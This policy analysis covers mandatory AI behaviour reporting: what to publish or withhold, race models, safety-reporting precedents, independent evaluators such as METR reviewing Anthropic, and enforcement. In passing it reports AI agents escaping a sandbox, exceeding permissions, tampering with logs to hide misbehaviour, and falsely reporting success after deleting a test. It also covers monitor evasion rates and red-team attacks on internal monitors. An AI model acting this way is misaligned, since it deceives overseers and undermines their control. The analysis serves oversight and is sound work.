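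The Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and it objected when Congress allowed the agency to disclose the data. The Court agreed that such data could be property, but held that Monsanto had no claim over data submitted after the law changed in 1978, because the company knew by then that they might become public. Monsanto had a possible claim over some earlier data, which it had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. A reporting law should therefore specify, before the first report is due, what will become public.

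The most commercially sensitive number in a behaviour report may be the amount of use, such as how many tasks a company's agents performed. A company that checks a random sample of 5,000 conversations can publish the sample size and the number of bad replies, which lets readers work out a rate without knowing how many conversations there were in total. Readers do need the total to interpret counts of rare events, but the company could round it.

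Attackers gain little from an overall rate. If 2% of jailbreak attempts succeed, an attacker still has to find out which ones. A breakdown by technique would tell them, and so would a list of the actions that a monitor tends to miss. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) add in *AI Model Registries* that the results of capability tests and risk assessments could show malicious users how to get dangerous help from a model. Security concerns therefore justify withholding details about weaknesses, often only until the developer fixes them. Software companies already do this when they fix a flaw before anyone announces it.

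Users' privacy is the strongest reason for withholding conversations, including ones with the names removed, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in ways that can identify them. Totals are much safer to publish, but small ones can still reveal things about individuals. Suppose a company finds 214 bad replies to people in crisis: 163 in English, 44 in Spanish and 7 in Welsh. Someone who already knows a little about one of the Welsh-speaking users might learn more from a table that also gives ages and dates. The US agency that runs Medicare avoids this by not publishing counts from 1 to 10. Hiding only the 7 wouldn't work, because anyone could subtract the other two numbers from 214. The company could instead report 51 for Welsh and Spanish together.

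Confidentiality can encourage candour when somebody has to admit a mistake. An engineer may not describe how she connected a test to the open internet if her account will appear in a newspaper. This argument for confidentiality applies to staff accounts, near misses, internal investigations and, to some extent, exploratory research. It does not apply to measurements such as how often a company's chatbot abandons a correct answer, because the company can calculate them without anyone admitting a mistake.

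A published figure can also be used as evidence in court. If a company reports that 4% of its replies to people in crisis were bad, a bereaved family's lawyer will use that to show that the company knew about the problem. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests safe harbours against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Legal protection doesn't require secrecy, though. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) compares 11 US systems for reporting harmful events. The one for vaccines shields manufacturers and healthcare providers from civil liability, yet the public can read the reports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives weaker protection for medical devices, where a company's report does not count as an admission that its product caused the injury. That seems about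 right for AI, since a broader shield could leave injured users without a remedy.

Kolt and colleagues also list damage to reputation among companies' concerns, and suggest removing the developer's name from some reports. That can work when only governments, other developers and experts see the reports, but not when the public does, because customers need to know whose chatbot the figures describe.

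### What rivals could learn

A more unusual argument is that openness could make a race between AI developers more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes this argument using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

In the model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so a team can move ahead by skimping on safety. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing to a rival.

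Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader's safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, is *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ to overtake, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity, the share of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins safely. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. A smaller gap lowers that level, so in this model information is dangerous when it reveals a close race. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 20% when the gap is 0.8 and 80% when the gap is 0.2.

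The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. No reporting rule could create those conditions, because developers test their own models. The relevant comparison is therefore between the last two columns. Openness increases the danger in the first row, makes no difference in the second and reduces it in the third.

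The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so a team slightly behind can still win. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in races that a small lead almost always decides. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and this benefit usually outweighs the harm from teams that discover they are close.

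*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence linking unsafe choices to being behind in a race. But the race was short and simplified, and the finding came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance.

All of this concerns capability. A report on alignment is closer to information about the level of safety, *s*, which the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model never see before choosing their own. The paper's result therefore gives no direct reason to hide a sycophancy rate. If companies could see each other's level of safety, one whose rival kept up its precautions would have less reason to fear falling behind by doing the same, but one whose rival cut them might follow. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an online essay, argues for a similar division, keeping capabilities private and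 sharing alignment work.

Some alignment findings do reveal capability, however. When OpenAI described how its long-running internal model had escaped its sandbox, competitors also learned that OpenAI had a model able to do that. Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In the model, a company that discovers a dangerous capability can warn the public. Defenders then take precautions, but a rival may infer that the company is ahead and speed up its own research. In one numerical example, the probability that the rival speeds up after a public warning is 61%. If companies can also warn defenders confidentially, that falls to 8%, and the warnings reduce accident risk by more than six times as much.

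Ding's example can also show what a mandate would do. The chance of an accident starts at 3.6%. If the law made companies publish every dangerous finding, the rival would always speed up after one, and the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If companies instead sent every finding confidentially to defenders, the chance would fall by 0.4 points, even though confidential warnings reach fewer defenders than public ones. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of each change matters. The rival speeds up because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a published finding suggests that the company is ahead. A rise in flattery doesn't indicate who is ahead, so publishing it should not have this effect.

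*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about capabilities. In its model, two companies can both hold back because each expects that if it cheats, the other will resume racing. If progress stays hidden for a time L, a company that cheats can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices, where g is the speed of safety work as a fraction of full development speed. If g is one half and progress stays hidden for a year, the lead equals six months of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, cheating becomes advantageous once the delay exceeds a certain length, and the companies stop holding back.

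Even then, more openness is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same economists, companies that only partly trust each other may each use better information to wait for the other to stop first.

Ding's argument for secrecy is stronger when companies are racing, while Fudenberg and Koh's argument for openness is stronger when companies are trying to slow down together. Several heads of AI companies endorsed slowing down in September 2026, so the second case is a real possibility. A reasonable arrangement for both cases is to give a regulator, or an independent evaluator working inside the company, immediate access to information about what unreleased models can do. The regulator or evaluator could then confirm that the company was keeping to an agreed limit without publishing its scores.

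### Pilots, nuclear plants and medical devices

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was a response to such failures. Pilots, controllers and others send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system because pilots did not want to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

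A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. The reporting system has received more than two million reports, and Gailmard and colleagues credit the approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

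Pilots probably wrote many reports that they would not have written without confidentiality. But because reporting is voluntary and the identifying details are gone, nobody can use the database to compare airlines or calculate how often a mistake happens. Confidentiality also protects individuals who made honest mistakes, not airlines that would prefer to hide a poor record. For AI, confidentiality suits an engineer's account of a near miss far better than a company's error rate.

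The nuclear industry uses both confidential judgements and published figures. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are confidential, but a bad one can still hurt a company, because chief executives learn how their plants compare with others and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

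The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, publishes a separate set of indicators every quarter, coloured green, white, yellow or red. One counts unplanned emergency shutdowns over the past year:

shutdowns × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor was running

A reactor with two such shutdowns in 8,000 hours scores 1.75, which is green. With four, it scores 3.5, which is above the limit of 3 and turns the indicator white. The definition and the limits are public, so a plant's neighbours can check the result. The NRC makes a narrow exception for plant security, withholding some findings that could help attackers.

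Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after INPO was founded. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but regulation also became stricter, and owners had financial reasons to keep reactors running. Private pressure could also be slow. By 1987, INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but people living nearby had no access to its warnings. The NRC shut the plant down that year after learning that operators had slept on duty.

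Public indicators can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, and the plant's indicators had given no warning. This is a good reason to have both systems, since an experienced inspector may notice poor maintenance that the indicators don't measure.

The FDA's experience with medical devices is a warning about secrecy. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and doctors and researchers can search the reports in a public database called MAUDE. Starting in the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report for each event. This "alternative summary reporting" saved work for manufacturers and the FDA, but the summaries went into an internal database.

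In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that the internal database had received at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the internal one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports, so a surgeon who looked up the device would have seen less than 1% of the total. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the old data, covering about 5.7 million incidents since 1999. It later moved staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class.

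None of the six grounds justified hiding the number of stapler malfunctions. The summaries themselves were sensible, and a newer FDA programme publishes malfunction summaries in the public database with the number of events each one covers. Much of the harm came from surgeons being unable to tell that MAUDE was incomplete. An AI report that withholds incidents should at least include the number withheld.

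### Four ways to divide the information

A legislature could require full publication, public aggregates with a confidential annex, reports to a regulator only, or publication after a delay.

| Option | What the public gets | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything, including transcripts and test items | Test items the company no longer uses | Exposes users and unrepaired weaknesses |
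| Public aggregates with a confidential annex | Rates, versions, methods and a list of what is missing | Most behaviour figures | Companies may put too much in the annex |
| Regulator only | Little or nothing | Unrepaired weaknesses; capabilities of unreleased models | Customers can't act, and the regulator might not |
| Delayed release | Everything, after a set time | Repaired weaknesses; models that are now on sale | The figures may describe a system nobody uses any more |

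The most detailed proposals for AI lean towards secrecy. Kolt and colleagues would send information about training and deployment only to governments. Safety test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute reports themselves. This would help developers learn from one another and give them a reason to join. But the scheme has no separate tier for the public, so customers would depend on others to act on the information.

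McKernon and colleagues propose a confidential government register of advanced models, which developers would check or update twice a year. The public could find out only whether a model was on it. They give several practical reasons for this, including that a private register would be quicker to set up and meet less resistance from companies. That may be true, but it only supports keeping the register private at first. Developers would tell the government which safety measures they monitor and what level triggers a response, which is mostly information about procedures. The resulting figures would be easier to publish than much of the register's other content, such as details of a model's design.

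Gailmard and colleagues favour more public disclosure. They would make reports mandatory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for lesser ones, and give the public access to anonymised data. All 11 reporting systems they studied, including the aviation one, give the public at least some access. Outside researchers have used the FDA's drug reports to find dangerous interactions that nobody had noticed, a benefit that would be lost if only regulators could see the reports.

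The best default for AI is to publish aggregate figures, with a confidential annex. Delaying publication is useful for particular items but is a poor general rule, because figures published a year late could describe a version several updates old. Without firm limits on the annex, companies will gradually move anything awkward into it. A company that withholds an item should have to name one of the grounds for doing so and give a date when that ground will lapse or be reviewed. The regulator, not the company, should make the final decision.

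### A sample report

The table applies this approach to an invented company that sells a chatbot and a coding agent. It covers one quarter.

| Item | Result | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot versions and dates of use | Three versions | Public; routing rules in the annex | Routing rules may be trade secrets |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 6.1% of 5,000 test questions, up from 4.8% | Public | No ground applies |
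| Bad replies to people in crisis | 214 in a sample of 5,350 (4.0%) | Public | No ground applies to the total |
| The same, by language | 163 English, 44 Spanish, 7 Welsh | Public as 163 and 51; full split in the annex | Privacy |
| Tasks performed by the agent | 15.2 million | Public as "about 15 million"; exact number in the annex | Trade secrets |
| Tasks in which the agent exceeded its permissions | 3.2 per 100,000 | Public | No ground applies |
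| Planted violations that the monitor caught | 81% overall, 52% for one type | Public overall; types in the annex | Attackers |
| Successful jailbreak attempts | 2.3% overall, 38% for one technique | Public overall; technique in the annex until repaired, with a review every 90 days | Attackers |
| Near misses | Three | Number public now; anonymised accounts public after investigation | Candour |
| Current test items and grading instructions | Full set | Annex; public once retired | Prevents training on the test |
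| Sampled conversations | 5,350 | Stay with the company, where an inspector can read them | Privacy |
| Permission breaches by an unreleased model | 11 per 100,000 tasks | Public, without the model's name or workload | Rivals, for the details only |
| Capability scores of that model | Full results | Annex immediately; public at release or after one year, whichever is sooner | Rivals and attackers |

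The company would most like to withhold the 4.0% figure for people in crisis, and its lawyers would cite liability. The law could address that concern by stating, as the FDA's rules do, that a report is not an admission of fault. The figure should stay public because it is what a parent or school choosing a chatbot most needs to know.

Whether to publish the monitor's 81% catch rate is harder to decide. An attacker could learn from it that about one violation in five gets through, but readers need it to interpret the line above. If the monitor found all the known cases and catches real violations as often as planted ones, the true rate is about 4.0 per 100,000 tasks, not 3.2. The case for withholding the type of violation with the 52% catch rate is clearer, because an attacker who knew the type would know exactly what to try, and readers don't need it.

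The company would publish the number of near misses immediately, so that the public would not mistake a lack of published accounts for a lack of near misses. Engineers' accounts would go to the regulator without their names, and to the public later. As in aviation, engineers would be protected from punishment for honest mistakes but not for deliberate violations.

The unreleased model is the hardest case. If the company plans to release it, the public has a good reason to know that its breach rate is more than three times that of the agent on sale. Rivals would learn from the published rate that the company has an unreleased agent, which they probably assume already, but not how long it can work alone or what it can do. If a particular breach revealed a new and dangerous ability, Ding's argument would apply, and the account should go to the regulator and to the people who can defend against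 that ability. The breach would still count towards the published rate, and the public report would state that the annex contains one further account, withheld because of rivals, and give the date of the next review.

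## Checking that the reports are true

In the sample report, the invented company found bad replies in 214 of 5,350 conversations with people in crisis, or 4.0%. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that figure is right. Its staff might have misread their own definition of a bad reply, sampled a week with unusually few problems or made the number up.

### What a checker needs

To test the figure properly, a checker needs:

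- the raw logs, meaning the stored conversations and a record of which version of the system produced each one;
- the definitions and grading instructions that applied that quarter;
- the code that drew the sample, so that running it again selects the same 5,350 conversations;
- the right to draw a different sample;
- the freedom to publish the result.

With the logs, definitions and code, a checker can repeat the company's calculation and catch mistakes in grading or arithmetic. Checking whether the company chose its conversations badly requires a fresh sample. Suppose the checker draws 500 other conversations and finds 35 bad replies, or 7%. If both samples came from the same population, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 times. A small second sample can therefore expose a big misstatement, but not an understatement of half a percentage point, because the sampling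 error in the company's own figure is about that large.

A fresh sample doesn't help if the company has deleted the worst conversations from the logs. The checker could open ordinary accounts, keep copies of any bad replies, and later look for those conversations in the company's records. If the company had removed half of all bad conversations at random, a checker with copies of five would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one missing from the records. A company can also send the regulator a daily hash of its logs, a short code that changes if anybody alters a record. The hash can reveal later tampering, but it can't show that the company failed to store a record in the first place.

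AI agents, as well as a company's staff, might tamper with a log. METR, the evaluation organisation that received transcripts from Anthropic after its break-ins, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR wants companies to protect their observability tools, which record what agents do, as critical security infrastructure, according to its *Updates*. At a minimum, an agent should not be able to edit its own log.

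Anyone checking a report also needs to know what the company searched. After Anthropic disclosed the first three of its break-ins, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a follow-up letter asking which period, models and kinds of test its search had covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the fourth came to light because staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Having to prepare records for an outside reviewer therefore improved the company's search, even before METR had read them.

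### From testing the product to working inside the company

Outsiders can test a public chatbot without permission, and some users publish their own logs. Zhang used such logs to measure a second fault in coding agents, overstating their success. In one case, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions. Work like this can show that a fault exists and roughly how common it is among people who share their logs, but it can't show that a developer's figure for all its users is wrong.

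In a document review, the company shows an evaluator its report and some of the evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and gave interviews. A reviewer can find gaps in an argument, and sometimes plain errors, this way. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which, METR noticed, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support the conclusion. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

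An evaluator can learn more by trying to defeat a safeguard. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That autumn, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and also succeeded. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from agents working inside the companies. Each exercise covers a company at one moment, so it needs repeating as often as the figures it supports are reported.

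| Level | What the checker sees | What it can catch | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the public product | Replies to its own prompts, and logs that users share | Faults the company says it has fixed | A wrong rate for all users |
| Document review | The report and selected evidence | Weak arguments, miscounts | Evidence the company didn't select |
| Exercises inside the company | One safeguard, for a few weeks | Monitors that miss violations | Changes after the exercise |
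| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, messages and staff | Selective samples, undisclosed incidents | Whatever the evaluators lack the time or the authority to pursue |

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The fullest public test of these methods so far concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August that covers the company's models up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". As ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), no category went above "low", but Anthropic kept automated research at that rating less confidently than before because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

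Anthropic's argument about misalignment rests on eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It thinks severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour unnoticed is very unlikely. For severe misbehaviour limited to certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. If one of these judgements is wrong, it expects monitoring, sandboxes and human review to prevent a catastrophe in most cases. It is less confident about a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment, where it calls prevention "somewhat likely". It also claims that it has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have engineered misalignment deliberately.

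Several of these claims depend on things that are hard to observe. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, that their abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent faults may be harder to find than it expects. The public also can't fully assess the argument, because Anthropic published a redacted version and kept a fuller one internal. It says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

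### What METR concluded

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

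This kind of agreement won't last long. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, while reassurance from good safeguards might carry over to later models. Someone who compared only the ratings would see that Anthropic and METR agree on "low" but miss this difference.

The reviewers had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold each example, but together the omissions made the company look better. Readers would not have learned this from a list of the withheld items and the reason for each. A reporting law should therefore let the checker state whether the withheld evidence strengthens or weakens the public conclusion.

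The terms of the October review were poor. METR worked only from the internal report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither. After the company commented, METR changed some wording and improved a method but did not change its conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because if Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, the public might never have known that it existed.

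METR had much better access for its November work. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive other data, and METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Users of a reporting scheme would care more about that disagreement than the shared conclusion, because a threshold is supposed to trigger action before the risk becomes high.

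Better access came with more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

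Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to combine it. So outsiders can't rely on METR's interpretation alone. They would need a second evaluator with the same access to see whether it reached the same view. Interpretation matters less for a count of bad replies, because two checkers can grade the replies by the same instructions. This is one more reason to build a mandate around counts.

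### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to giving them this access whether or not other companies did the same.

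On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access. Repeatable tests matter even more for regular reports, because a new team using a new method each quarter would produce findings that nobody could compare.

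Syzov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (2026) gives more of the terms. The team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. METR describes a broader right for its November assessments, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. A law should set the redaction categories so that they don't vary between agreements.

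A month before those terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because METR isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

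Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff. METR had told reporters that it employed about 35 people, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Lastly, METR has no authority over Anthropic, which invited it in and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

METR's record is the best answer to the charge about independence. In May, October and November it published criticisms of Anthropic, including that the company had miscounted its own survey and might already have crossed its own warning threshold. But in all three reviews METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low. It may well have agreed because the conclusion was right, but this means nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use. Money for more staff is less of a problem than it was, since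 METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

The point about authority, which Gyges considers the least important, is the hardest to answer. METR can put pressure on Anthropic by publishing criticism, but it can't compel the company to hand over a file or to maintain METR's access after a quarrel. No outside body chose METR. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, could have requested an external review but had not. Even if the trust had made that request, the choice of reviewer would have stayed within Anthropic's structure.

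A legislature could keep METR's methods but change how evaluators are chosen and paid. A regulator would approve the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and appoint them for a fixed term that the company couldn't cut short. Evaluators would have to disclose gifts of computing power as they would cash, and switch to evaluating a different company every few years so that they didn't become too close to any one of them.

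Mandatory reporting would also require rules on the evaluators' own security, because an evaluator with access to several companies' secrets is an obvious target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Auditors under the White House accord

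The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 may make outside checking much more common. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

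The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards. An audit checks a company's conduct against a rule, and until the rule exists, an auditor can only check it against the company's own promises. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which covers anything from an accounting firm checking procedures to a METR team reading internal messages. The commitments are voluntary. Most of Gyges' objections would also apply to an auditor whom the company hires, pays and can replace.

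Ordinary auditors could still be useful for regular behaviour reports. They could redraw a sample, check that staff used the right version of a definition, and reconcile the number of conversations with the logs, which is close to what accountants already do. Deciding whether a new kind of behaviour is dangerous requires specialists, but they could work for a different firm.

### The clinical trials that went unreported

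A good rule can fail because nobody enforces it. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors have a reason to delay, since a disappointing result can hurt a product or a career. Doctors who see only the good results will overestimate a treatment.

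*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers the 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors reported only 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) by the end of the study. On-time reporting had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, which suggests that some of the failures came from a lack of staff and routine rather than a wish to hide anything.

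The Food and Drug Administration had the power to fine late sponsors but had not fined anyone. The law allows a fine of up to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation, and up to the same amount for each further day if the sponsor fails to correct the violation within 30 days of a formal notice. Without notices, a sponsor's maximum fine stayed the same no matter how late it was.

In February 2020 a federal court held that the government had wrongly excused a large group of older trials from reporting. In April 2021 the FDA issued its first formal notice of noncompliance, to the drug company Acceleron. The FDA had sent other sponsors preliminary warning letters, and these had some effect, since most recipients then filed their results. But by early 2025 the agency had issued only a handful of formal notices and no fines.

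An AI regulator could avoid the worst of this by starting daily penalties automatically on the day after a report is due. It should also publish a list of which reports are due, received and late. DeVito and colleagues could count late trials without an inspection because the register made the dates public. These measures only address lateness, and a report that arrives on time can still be false.

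### Legal tools against false reports

California's SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements by developers about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Some exception like this is necessary, because fining every mistake as small as Anthropic's survey miscount, which was off by one, would encourage companies to publish as little as possible.

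The danger is that a company could honestly believe its 4.0% figure only because it never checked the classifier that produced it. A drafter could limit the exception to companies that carried out the required checks, such as hand-labelling a sample, and corrected the figure within, say, 30 days of learning that it was wrong. SB 53's ban also wouldn't cover a false sycophancy rate, because flattery isn't a catastrophic risk, so a law on behaviour reports would need its own ban.

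Penalties must account for the chance of getting caught. If a false figure earns a company $20 million in extra sales and the regulator detects one false figure in four, the fine must exceed $80 million to make lying unprofitable. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models that gives the regulator misleading information can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Fines that large suit deliberate falsehoods rather than bad scores, for the same reasons that apply to gaming.

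A regulator cannot prove that a figure was false if the evidence no longer exists. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts its published documents must keep the unredacted information for five years. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by making developers keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to repeat them. Behaviour reports need this stronger duty, applied to the sampled conversations, labels, code and grading instructions. Keeping millions of private conversations for years would be a serious intrusion, so the law could limit long-term storage to the sample and strictly control access to it.

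Often only an employee will know that something is wrong, for example that a manager changed the grading instructions the week before a report was due. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But someone who grades a chatbot's replies to people in crisis may not count as such staff, and many of the people who label conversations are contractors. A reporting law should protect anyone who helps to produce a figure, including contractors and embedded evaluators, and let them take evidence straight to the regulator despite any confidentiality agreement.

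## Judging whether a reporting requirement has worked

A developer could publish accurate figures on time for years without changing how its system behaves. Other disclosure laws offer decades of evidence on when publication changes conduct, although one of the most famous results has not held up well.

### From a published figure to a change in conduct

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies and described the chain of events such policies rely on. An organisation publishes information, readers notice and understand it, they act on it, and the organisation sees their reaction and changes what it does. A policy can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. For example, a nutrition label meant to reduce heart disease hasn't done so if it makes shoppers switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat.

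For AI, a reporting requirement can fail even if the figures are accurate. Readers may misunderstand them, as journalists did when they treated pounds of toxic chemicals as a ranking of health risks and labelled some factories the "worst" polluters. Readers who do understand the figures may be unable to act on them, either because switching costs too much or because they are not customers; cancelling a subscription would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents, for example.

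Readers may also want something different from what the legislature wants. OpenAI thinks GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because its training rewarded answers that users liked, so a high sycophancy rate might not deter everyone. If customers leave, the developer has to work out why. Fung and colleagues give the example of a cereal maker that blames a rival's advertising for falling sales when shoppers are really responding to the label. AI companies change their prices and models so often that they could easily make the same mistake.

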